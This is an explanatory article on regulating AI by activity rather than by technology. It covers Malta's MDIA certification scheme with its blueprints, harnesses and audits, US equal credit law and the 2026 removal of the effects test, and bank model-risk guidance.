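# Regulating AI by sector or activity, with technical checks by a technology regulator

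## Regulating an activity and regulating a technology

Activity-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) imposes legal duties based on what a person or firm does, such as lending money, prescribing medicine, driving a vehicle or paying benefits, whatever tools they use. If the law forbids a bank to refuse loans because of race, the ban applies whether the bank uses a clerk, a spreadsheet or a machine-learning model to make the decision. The main alternative is to regulate AI as a technology, with duties that apply to a system because of how it works.

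Supporters of the activity-based approach usually want to leave each field to its sector regulator, the public body that already oversees it, such as a financial or medicines authority. Many of these bodies have few staff who can judge software. One answer is a technology regulator, a public body with expertise in systems rather than in any one field of use. Malta created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) by law in 2018 as such a regulator. Other Maltese authorities can require a technical check under its supervision.

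### Activity-based and technology-based rules

An activity-based rule places a legal duty on anyone who performs an activity, whether by hand, with ordinary software or with AI. A technology-based rule applies because a system uses a given technology. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, calling rules that govern activities and consequences "tech-neutral" and rules that govern particular technical implementations "tech-specific".

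*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a law that forbids insurers to discriminate against applicants with a law that forbids every AI system to discriminate. If an insurer scores applicants with a printed points table, only the insurance law applies, even though the table could carry the same prejudice as a trained model. The AI law covers a home energy system that learns when its owner sleeps, yet bias towards one household's habits is what the owner wants, as Ellul and colleagues point out.

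A technology-based rule also depends on a definition of the technology, and firms can design around that definition. Wang and colleagues give the example of European Union legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered by recombinant DNA techniques. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and so obtained commercially desirable traits without falling under the legislation. The resulting crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier.

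Technology-based rules are still useful because a regulator can measure the computing power used to train a model without studying every purpose the model might serve, and can step in before anyone deploys it. Wang and colleagues would keep such rules for cases where an activity-based rule is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

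Activity-based rules also have gaps. A statute that doesn't mention AI can still fit it badly, because legislators often wrote these rules with a human being in mind. Many professional statutes place duties on a registered natural person, and a firm can supply the service only through that person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an AI system that drafts or advises in such a profession is neither the person nor the firm.

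Most laws mix the two kinds of rule. Colorado's 2024 AI law set requirements for developers of "high-risk" AI systems across many fields. Such a law applies only when a system counts as AI and someone uses it for a purpose the law covers. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. "High-risk" is a legal label for uses of AI that carry mandatory duties, and laws differ on who may apply it and by what test.

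Sector regulators also write rules about technology. By 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required developers of high-consequence medical software to use specific software engineering practices, according to *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term review based at Stanford University. The FDA imposed these requirements because the software had a medical use, but compliance depended on how engineers wrote the code.

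### Setting the duty, checking the system, enforcing

People use the word "regulate" for three separate jobs. Setting the duty means deciding what an operator must or must not do. Checking the system means gathering evidence about how a particular piece of software works and behaves. Enforcing means acting against an operator that breaks the duty, for example with a fine or the loss of a permit. A single public body can do all three jobs, or several bodies can divide them.

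Driverless cars show how regulators can divide the work. Ellul and colleagues suggest that a transport authority might require certification for them. The transport authority would be the lead authority, the body that has the final say over the activity and can make a technical check a condition of permission. An independent auditor would examine the software and report to the technology regulator, which would decide whether to issue a certificate. The hand-off is the step in which the lead authority requires this evidence and relies on another body to organise or judge it. The transport authority would still decide whether the cars may carry passengers.

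Five kinds of body can take part, with different powers:

| Body | Setting the duty | Checking the system | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Writes the statute | Usually leaves this to others | Creates powers and penalties |
| Lead authority | Adds detailed rules where statute allows | Does this itself if it has the staff, or requires a check | Investigates, penalises, withdraws permission |
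| Technology regulator | Sets conditions for its own certificates | Approves auditors and reviews their reports | Can refuse a certificate |
| Private auditor | No role | Examines the system and reports | No role |
| The firm | No role in law, but describes what its system should do | Tests its own system | Corrects faults and obeys orders |

Under the Maltese framework, a certificate for a system does not give its operator permission to carry out the activity. Certification is voluntary unless a lead authority or a law requires it, so some operators can work lawfully without a certificate.

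Engineers and trade officials have long called this checking conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as the demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled. The methods include declaration, testing, inspection and certification. The supplier makes the declaration, whereas certification comes from a third party, according to StandardsPortal, a reference site on standards. In accreditation, an outside body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work.

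The firm's own tests are often the cheapest evidence and draw on the best knowledge of the system, but the firm has an interest in the result. An outside auditor has less reason to be lenient, if it does not depend on the firm for its next contract. Public bodies also have a role when the requirements are regulatory, which is why *Learn the Basics*, an archived NIST guide, lists government separately from the supplier, the buyer and the independent third party.

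### What a technical check can establish

Technology assurance is independent evidence that a system does what its operator says it does, within stated limits. In Malta, an independent auditor approved by the MDIA provides this evidence through a systems audit. Ellul and colleagues describe what the auditor examines.

The operator first writes a blueprint, a document that explains what the system does, how it works and what its limits are. The auditor checks the code against the blueprint. The operator must normally also build a harness, software that monitors inputs and outputs and responds when they cross the disclosed limits. A separate forensic node stores those inputs and outputs in real time, along with any data that could help explain how the system reached a result. An audit can provide evidence that a system matches its description, stays within its limits and keeps records that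 an investigator could use.

Reading the code of a system that learns from data is not enough, because an algorithm without bugs can still give wrong answers if its training examples were too few or unbalanced. Ellul and colleagues imagine a program that identifies dog breeds but never checks whether the picture shows a dog, so it assigns a breed to a cat. Evaluators look for such failures by holding back some data and comparing the system's answers with the known outcomes. This works best for a system with one defined task. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, because it can be put to many uses, often by firms other than its developer.

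Even a thorough technical check cannot settle whether an activity is lawful. If an insurer's blueprint states that its model sets prices partly by postcode, an auditor can confirm that the code does this, but the insurance regulator or a court must decide whether the practice is unlawful discrimination. The answer may be far from obvious. AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* (2021), a later edition of a chapter from the Stanford panel's 2016 report, notes that a postcode can correlate with race even when the model never receives race as an input.

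Maltese auditors do look at legal and ethical matters. The framework has 63 controls under headings that include fairness and the prevention of harm, and auditors examine whether the design process took account of applicable law. This provides useful evidence about how the developers worked, but it does not establish whether a particular refusal of insurance was lawful.

An audit also cannot settle whether an activity is wise. A surveillance camera might recognise faces very accurately, stay within every disclosed limit and keep perfect records, but a citizen who objects to surveillance in a public square would still have the same objection. Ellul and colleagues accept this, and propose that surveillance laws should decide how anyone may conduct surveillance, whatever equipment they use.

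The evidence also goes out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as developers alter the model or the software around it and users change their behaviour. They want audit findings to state explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Malta's framework requires a new audit after every material change and at renewal every two years, so how often a system is audited depends partly on what counts as material.

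Audits also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. They add that auditing complements regulation and cannot replace it, because auditors need meaningful standards to audit against.

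### How the idea developed

The US approach to AI was already sector-specific when AI100's first study panel reported in September 2016. Separate federal agencies dealt with medical devices, drones, consumer products and financial markets. The consensus in the panel's chapter on law was that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and the risks differ greatly between domains. The panel thought different industries would need their own rules for software that used AI, though it recognised that it was tempting to create new institutions to gather expertise and set AI standards across many fields.

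The same panel was less confident that government could write and apply those rules. AI100 says that officials without technical expertise may block a promising application, or may take industry technologists at their word and approve a sensitive one with too little scrutiny. The panel also noted that developers often build software from components used in many fields. It thought that holding every component maker to the standards of medical software was neither feasible nor desirable, but that unregulated use of the same components in safety-critical products was also unwise, and it did not resolve this conflict.

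In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reached a similar position for the United Kingdom, concluding that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate "at this stage" and that existing sector regulators were best placed to consider what their fields needed. The committee warned that the extra burden on these regulators could be substantial, and recommended seeking the National Audit Office's advice on how to resource them. The government agreed with the committee's position on regulation and, in response to the concern about resources, pointed to a £10 million fund for regulators to develop new approaches and a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

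In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett surveyed existing definitions of AI and found that they failed the most important requirements for a legal definition. He advised policymakers to define the scope of a law by the risks they wanted to reduce. He included technical approaches, such as reinforcement learning, among the causes of risk that a law might name, alongside applications such as facial recognition, so his position is not purely activity-based.

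The Maltese paper of April 2021 combined the case for sector rules with a role for a working institution, the MDIA. Ellul and colleagues argued that the laws and authorities for each activity should set binding duties, while one technology regulator should organise technical checks for all of them, so that finance, health and communications could share scarce experts. This was a practical way to address the shortage of expertise that had worried the Stanford panel. Three of the six authors held senior posts at the MDIA and two worked for the accounting firm KPMG in Malta, so they were partly defending their own institution. They left lead authorities and legislators to decide the large question of which activities were risky enough to need a mandatory check.

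The disagreement continues. A writer on the website of Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, argues that existing rules on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination already cover most potential uses of AI. In November 2025 the British minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra similarly told the House of Lords that AI was already regulated, under a "context-specific approach" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Lord Holmes was still pressing for a cross-sector AI bill in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026).

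Part of the dispute is over who pays for technical checks, which the choice between regulating an activity and regulating a technology does not settle. A sector regulator that checks systems itself needs specialist staff. If it requires an outside audit, the operator may have to pay, and an auditor who depends on the operator for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, measures to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. It is therefore useful to ask of any scheme, whether it governs loans, medicines, vehicles or welfare payments, who sets the duty, who checks the system, who pays, and what the results were.

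## Credit scoring and the argument for activity-based rules

Lending is a useful test of activity-based rules because US law has governed credit decisions for half a century. In 2021, Ellul and colleagues used credit scoring to support their case for such rules. US regulators have since withdrawn or rewritten several of the rules that made credit scoring a good example.

### The argument and its premises

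Joshua Ellul chaired the MDIA, Stephen McCarthy was its first chief executive and Trevor Sammut was its chief regulatory officer. Their co-authors were the two KPMG staff and Gordon Pace, a professor of computer science at the University of Malta. Their interest in the conclusion does not show whether its premises are true.

The argument starts from the difficulty of defining AI. Ellul and colleagues accept that experts agree about the clear cases, but a law also has to classify everything in between. A credit scorecard is one of these in-between cases. A lender fits a statistical formula to its past loans, turns the formula into a table of points and refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. The MDIA's criteria for certifying an AI system would probably admit a spreadsheet that does this, because they require the software's logic to rest on datasets and the software to have at least one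 of four qualities, such as predicting results for new inputs. The word "technology" is even broader. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, use it for any combination of tools, processes and techniques that extends human capability, which would include a printed table of points.

Ellul and colleagues next argue that a person, ordinary software and AI can all make the same wrong decision. A payment service can let an unlawful transaction through whether it screens payments with a trained model, a list of fixed rules or a team of clerks. If the chance of such a mistake were reason enough to regulate AI, they argue, it would also be reason enough to regulate all software and all manual work. They reject that result because most activities need no regulation, and conclude that lawmakers should choose the activities that do. The harm can therefore happen without AI, but tools may differ in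 how often they cause it, on what scale and how easy it is to detect. Most objections to the argument start from these possible differences.

Laws already cover many of the activities that worry people. In lending, discrimination was a problem in manual scoring systems long before software, and Congress passed a law against it in 1974. Ellul and colleagues see no sense in duplicating such a law for AI. Their argument assumes that the existing law is adequate and that lawmakers and regulators will keep it adequate.

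The remaining premise is that a duty on all AI would burden harmless systems. The main example is a film recommender that one person runs at home, trained on that person's tastes and on facts about films. Ellul and colleagues then imagine that it also learns from other customers, and ask why anyone should treat its suggestions differently from a film critic's. They accept that privacy law might apply, but see no need for a general check on the algorithm. The home energy system that learns when its owner sleeps is another example. A shorter conference version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, Pace and colleagues, 2021), adds that one engine for identifying preferences could serve a film recommender or an advertising campaign to influence voters, and that regulating the engine would treat both alike.

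These examples count against a duty on every AI system. They are much weaker against a law such as Colorado's of 2024, which applied to AI only when it was used for certain purposes and so would not cover a film recommender. Against that kind of law, the argument has to rely on the boundary problem and on the claim that existing rules are adequate. Ellul and colleagues also limited the argument to AI built for particular tasks and left artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, for later work.

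### Equal credit law and the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) made it unlawful for any creditor to discriminate on the basis of sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, as well as income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The prohibition does not mention any method of making credit decisions. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation B. In 2011 responsibility for them passed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that changed part of this system, traces this history.

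US law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as refusing a loan because of the applicant's race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that harms a protected group more than others and has no legitimate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and in 1977 the Federal Reserve Board applied it to lending as the "effects test". The Board relied on congressional committee reports, one of which cited *Griggs* as a guide.

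Regulation B did address technology to some extent. It defined credit scoring systems, and an official comment on that definition noted that neutral factors in such a system could be challenged under the effects test.

To see how the test worked, suppose a loan officer decides applications at one branch of a bank and a machine-learning model decides them at another. Each handles 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and approves 600 from A and 420 from B. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70. At group A's rate, each branch would have approved another 180 applicants from group B.

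The effects test treats the officer and the model alike. The gap is a reason to examine the policy that produced it, and the bank can then try to justify that policy. If both branches count a short time in the current job against applicants, the bank might show that such applicants default more often. It would not matter whether the officer learned the pattern from experience or the model found it in data. Because the test looks at outcomes and ignores the technology, it is the best support that lending law offers to Ellul and colleagues.

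A test of intention is harder to apply evenly to loan officers and models. A court can question a loan officer, read the officer's emails and compare how the officer treated similar applicants. A model has no motive to investigate. If the bank gave it race as an input, the case is fairly simple. Otherwise the court has to examine the intentions of the people who chose the training data, the inputs and the result to predict, and they may have intended only to forecast accurately. If the model reproduced an old pattern of refusals that nobody noticed, an intention test may find no one at fault.

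### The duty to explain a refusal

ECOA also entitles people to a statement of specific reasons when a creditor refuses their application, closes their account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise their credit limit. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, collects the detailed requirements. The creditor must give the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it considered. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. If a scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car, the creditor must disclose that, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repayment. The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted.

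The notice is meant to give applicants the reason for a decision so that they can correct a mistake or try to become a better risk. It is also meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate, because they know they must explain their decisions.

The loan officer can carry out this duty fairly easily. The officer notes that the applicant has large debts and says so in the letter. A points table is nearly as simple, because anyone can see where the applicant lost the most points.

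There may be more than one valid way to divide a learned model's estimate among its inputs. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, and the model estimates 14% for an applicant with heavy debts and an irregular income. With only one of these features, or neither, the estimate would be 8%, so the extra 6 percentage points come entirely from the combination. An explanation method that starts at 8%, adds the debts and then adds the irregular income will attribute all 6 points to income. If it adds them in the reverse order, it will attribute all 6 to debt. A method that averages the two orders will attribute 3 points to each. All three calculations are correct, but the refusal letter could give different reasons depending on which one the bank used.

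The bank can solve the problem by naming both inputs when there are only two. But several hundred interacting inputs can be ordered in far too many ways to calculate one by one, so the software often has to approximate. The CFPB warned in a note to the circular that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

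The CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It also rejected the defence that a lender does not understand its own methods. A duty attached to lending therefore limited the technology without an AI statute, and lenders remained free to use any model whose decisions they could explain.

A loan officer's explanation for a refusal may be no more truthful than a model's, because people sometimes give a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. A model's refusal is harder to explain, but a false explanation of it may be easier to expose. If the bank has kept the model and the applicant's data, an investigator can rerun the decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with an officer's judgement.

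### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its circular on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The list in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also includes a 2023 circular on how lenders should use the sample refusal forms in Regulation B. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the CFPB did not want anyone to enforce these documents while it reviewed its guidance, but said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not question the content of the documents.

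ECOA and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons for adverse actions. The CFPB's web page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notices of adverse action among the subjects covered. Much of the withdrawn circular quoted or restated these rules. A lender could now argue that its model's complexity excuses a vague letter, and it would no longer have to answer the circular's statement to the contrary, but the rules themselves offer little support for the argument.

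The change to the effects test went much further. A presidential order of April 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed amending Regulation B that November and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. The regulation now states that ECOA does not recognise the effects test. The rule took effect on 21 July, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports.

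The CFPB's main reason was the wording of ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It reasoned that an antidiscrimination law covers such claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB found no such language in ECOA and decided that committee reports could not make up for this. It also feared that lenders would take race or sex into account to avoid liability, and that uncertainty about effects would deter them from trying cheaper or more innovative methods.

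The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the proposal. Many commenters who opposed ending the effects test called it an important tool for finding discrimination as AI made lending more complex. Some supporters of the change replied that the ban on disparate treatment was enough protection, since it still covers a lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. This argument leaves out cases where a model uses a proxy without anyone intending it to.

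The courts have not settled the dispute. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May 2026, but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. The last deadline for written arguments is 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts filed a second case on 29 October. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA permits disparate-impact claims.

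The invented bank's ratio of 0.70 now matters much less under ECOA. The CFPB would have to look for intent to discriminate at both branches, and intent is easier to investigate in the officer's case. The Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects, so the legal position may depend on whether the applicant wanted to buy a house or a car.

The new rule treats the loan officer and the model alike, as an activity-based rule should, so a single amendment weakened the protection against both. A separate duty on lenders that use AI might have survived, although a government opposed to effects tests could have removed that too.

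### How bank supervisors check models

Banking also shows that a sector regulator can organise technical checks without a technology regulator. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a third bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

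Under the new guidance, a bank would typically keep an inventory of its models and judge how much each one matters, based on its purpose and exposure. The bank can measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. It then validates its models, generally before first use and most thoroughly for those that matter most. Validators examine a model's design, assumptions and data, and compare its predictions with outcomes. If a credit model predicted that 5% of a group of borrowers would default and 9% did, the bank would consider recalibrating or rebuilding it. The bank keeps monitoring models in use, because customers and markets change.

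The Federal Reserve also describes "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who have the skill to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. If the model comes from a vendor, the bank may not see the code or the training data, but the guidance still treats validation by inside or outside experts as an important part of managing the risk. The bank pays for all this work and can use its own employees as the experts, whereas Malta's design relies on outside auditors whom the technology regulator has approved.

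The supervisors' 2026 guidance contains no enforceable standards, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its earlier guidance did not require them to validate models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

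The checks also serve a narrower purpose than equal credit law. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A validator could approve the hypothetical bank's model because it forecasts defaults very well, without asking why it accepts 60% of one group and 42% of the other. The OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models had an appendix on both safety and legal compliance, but the OCC rescinded that guidance on the day the new guidance appeared.

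The supervisors had to define the technology. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no such theory behind them. A points table that a lender derived from thousands of past loans might therefore count as a model, while a similar-looking table that an experienced manager drew up from memory would not, even though a lender could refuse the same applicant using either one.

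The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to determine suitable controls through its general risk management. The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to seek information soon on how banks use AI, including these systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that bankers must sort out many of the problems themselves.

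Under this exclusion, the detailed guidance would stop applying to a bank's credit scoring if the bank replaced a conventional scorecard with a generative model, even though it would still be making the same loans and would probably find the new system harder to validate. The agencies may have good reason to wait, since methods for testing numerical forecasts do not transfer easily to systems that generate text or take actions. Still, these sector regulators have made the amount of guidance depend on the technology a bank uses, and they provide the least for the newest technology.

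### Technique, old assumptions and scale

Some failures come from the technique itself. Poor training data can cause errors, and a system that keeps learning in use can develop faults it did not have when the lender tested it. Ellul and colleagues acknowledge that formally checking all of such a system's possible behaviour is likely to be intractable. A printed points table is much easier to check, so critics can reasonably argue that learned systems need their own rules.

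The Maltese approach separates the duty from the check. Lending law forbids discrimination whatever tool the lender uses, and the lending authority can require a check that suits the tool. This is a good approach, but someone still has to decide which systems need which check, as the bank supervisors found when they defined "model". A mistake there does less damage than a mistake about which systems the duty covers, because a lender whose system escapes the check still owes its applicants fair treatment and an explanation.

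Neutral wording can also hide old assumptions. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, argues that policy debates take place around an imagined setting, and that new social uses of technology can change that setting and undermine a regulation's aims. ECOA's notice duty fits this account. It discourages discrimination because lenders who expect to explain a decision will consider it more carefully. This works for a loan officer reviewing an application, but it may work less well for a model's developers, who make their choices long before the applicant appears and may never learn whom the model refused.

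A regulator can respond by updating the law for the activity. The official interpretations of Regulation B did this for scoring systems by requiring the reasons in a refusal letter to be factors that the system actually scored. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives this response some support. It lists problems that new technologies have raised in different parts of the law: electronic commerce in contract law, organ transplants in property law and computer hacking in criminal law. Specialists in each field seem best placed to fix the problems in their own area of law.

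*Recurring Dilemmas*, a second article by Bennett Moses (2007), describes technological change as often "the occasion for legal problems". A technology can prompt a change in the law without being what the law regulates. The spread of learned models can be a reason to reopen the rules on lending, and the revised rules can still apply to every lender. But someone has to keep the rules up to date. The CFPB's circular on complex algorithms was an update of this kind, and it lasted less than three years.

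Automation also increases the scale of a mistake. Suppose the loan officer decides 500 applications a year from each group, and the bank then uses the model nationwide for 500,000 from each. At approval rates of 60% and 42%, the officer approves 90 fewer people from group B than from group A. The model approves 90,000 fewer, although the ratio of the approval rates is 0.70 in both cases. Another officer might also approve an applicant whom the first turned down, whereas the model will give the same answer at every branch.

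Systems other than AI also operate at scale. Ellul and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a financial firm that lost $460 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of a bug in a trading algorithm. A law can address scale directly by imposing stricter duties on operators that make more decisions, and bank supervisors already scrutinize larger portfolios more closely. A threshold based on the number of decisions would also cover a points table used nationwide. Still, large, fast systems strengthen the case for a check before use, since a regulator that waits for complaints may act only after most of the harm is done.

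All of these replies assume that some authority is responsible for the activity. Lending has had one since the 1970s, but many activities have none. Ellul and colleagues give the example of large social media platforms, whose recommendation systems can look as harmless as a film recommender and still have strong effects on society. They regard this as a question about social media rather than AI, and do not claim to answer it. They suggest that lawmakers might write a new law or give a body the power to oversee the field, and that this body could be the technology regulator. In that case, the regulator would both set duties for an activity and organise the checks, two jobs that their design otherwise keeps separate.

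## Malta's technology regulator and how an authority calls on it

Malta gave one public body, the MDIA, the job of organising technical checks, and let the authorities for finance, health and other fields call on it. US bank supervisors, by contrast, expect each bank to check its own models. The MDIA began with blockchains and turned to AI about a year later.

### The two Acts of 2018

The Parliament of Malta's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act* (2018) created the MDIA and set its aims and powers. A companion law, the *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act* (2018), or Arrangements Act, lists what the MDIA may certify and on what conditions.

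Under Maltese law, a system that can receive a certificate is called an "innovative technology arrangement". In 2018 the list of these arrangements contained distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains) and smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically). It did not mention AI, but the minister for the digital economy could add other technologies on the MDIA's recommendation. Ganado Advocates' legal guide *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data 2021* (2021) links the original list to Malta's vision of a "Blockchain Island".

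On 3 October 2019 the MDIA published its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* for consultation, along with drafts on the blueprint and the audit. The programme opened in the summer of 2020, according to *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), an outside review of seven certification schemes and proposals.

A schedule to the MDIA Act lists the shortage of specialists as a reason for having a single technology regulator. Under the schedule, each authority should therefore have a specialised unit that knows enough to work with the MDIA, but should not build a full technical capacity of its own. The MDIA in turn should form teams that learn about each field.

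On each matter, one authority takes the lead and the other supports it. If the MDIA and another authority investigate the same system, the MDIA must follow the other's lead on matters within that authority's legal powers. These provisions apply only once the authorities have signed a memorandum. A Joint Regulatory Efficiency Board oversees their cooperation, and its chair can settle a deadlock with a final decision. The regulators for finance, gaming and communications nominate members of the board, while health and transport regulators attend only by invitation. The Act therefore provided better for cryptocurrency exchanges than for diagnostic tools or driverless cars.

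### Who can make a certificate compulsory

MDIA certification is voluntary unless a lead authority or another law requires it. According to *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology*, a MaltaCEOs article for business readers, the MDIA's reason is that the lead authority can best assess the risk of a particular business or system, and so should decide whether to require a certificate, for example as a condition of a licence.

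This is a good reason when the risk depends on how the software is used. The danger of a trading program depends on how much money it controls, whose money it is and how far losses could spread to other firms. The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) is likely to know more about these things than the MDIA. But a lead authority must first notice that software is risky, and the MDIA Act discourages it from hiring many of the people who would notice. The specialised units should help. The Act also requires public authorities to consult the joint board before they act on matters that may affect innovative technology.

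An operator can stay outside the scheme, but if it advertises a certifiable system as running in or from Malta, the advertisement must disclose that the MDIA has not recognised the system. Falsely claiming the MDIA's approval is an offence, for which an operator with no recognition faces a fine of €50,000 to €100,000.

Under the Arrangements Act, a certificate covers only the purposes and features it names, and it does not normally exempt the operator from any other law. A lead authority that asks for a certificate should therefore specify what it must cover. Otherwise, a trading firm could obtain one for the security of its customer accounts and leave the trading model unexamined.

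### What the operator must put in place

The operator must first prepare a blueprint. The MDIA's guidelines list eight headings for it, including the system's purposes, its limitations and its "failure modes", meaning how it responds to unexpected inputs. The operator must explain how it will test the results and, if it can calculate this, how accurate they are. Users must receive the information they rely on in intelligible English, and if this description conflicts with the code, the English prevails. For example, if a firm tells clients that they can withdraw their money at any time, but its software locks the money for 30 days, the firm cannot rely on the software to justify the delay.

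The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI-ITA Nomenclature* (2019) states that the harness can inspect incoming data for bias or contamination, as well as monitor inputs and outputs. The harness is useful for systems that learn, because a fairly simple program can stop a forbidden action even if nobody can predict everything the model will do.

An operator can omit the harness if it gives reasons, describes the risks and finds another way to contain them. Even a working harness can enforce only the limits that somebody thought to write down, and the MDIA made clear that it does not replace human checks.

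The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI-ITA Systems Audit Control Objectives* (2019) require an AI system's forensic node, which stores the system's records, to run around the clock in Malta and log all transactions relevant to the system. Maltese authorities can ask for access. The records help auditors check how the system has behaved since launch and help the operator see when a learning system began to change.

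The last safeguard is the technical administrator, a person or firm that must register with the MDIA and be able to intervene if the system causes a user material loss or materially breaks the law. Ellul and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from rewards and gradually begins to discriminate. The administrator must be able to halt the system and restore an earlier version, so the operator has to keep regular copies of the model.

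The administrator can be the operator's own employee, who may hesitate to switch off a profitable system. If the administrator fails to act and has no good reason, the Arrangements Act provides for the MDIA to intervene. The MDIA can relax the requirement where a technology makes intervention difficult, but this must then be disclosed in the certificate and the terms of service.

The framework's 63 controls, which also cover human autonomy and explicability, do not all suit every system. Ellul and colleagues write that an operator must consider every control and justify any omissions in the blueprint and ultimately to users.

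### A trading system from order to certificate

Ellul and colleagues suggest that a financial authority might require certification for automated trading platforms. Suppose the MFSA makes certification a condition of a licence, and an investment firm wants to use a model that buys and sells shares for its clients. The firm's blueprint states that the model will place no order above €100,000 and will stop trading for the day if the clients' holdings fall by 3%.

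The firm sends the MDIA its application, the blueprint, its business model and the first instalment of a fee. It also sends questionnaires about its directors and any shareholder with more than 25% of the company. The MDIA decides whether these people are fit and proper, whether the system seems eligible and whether the proposed technical administrator can do the job. If it is satisfied, it issues a letter of intent, which may list problems for the firm to fix.

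The firm then appoints an independent auditor from the MDIA's public register. Before the work begins, the MDIA confirms that the auditor is competent to examine this system. The report is due within three months of that confirmation. The audit follows ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. It sets out general principles on quality and ethics but nothing specific to AI, so the MDIA wrote its own objectives for the auditor to cover.

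One of these objectives requires the firm to keep a register that links each function in the blueprint to the relevant code and tests. The auditor can then find the code that enforces the order limit and confirm that the system rejects an order of €100,001. The auditor may be the only outsider who reads this code, because the MDIA Act gives the regulator no automatic right to confidential source code. If the regulator needs the code, it must accept conditions agreed with the firm or set by a court.

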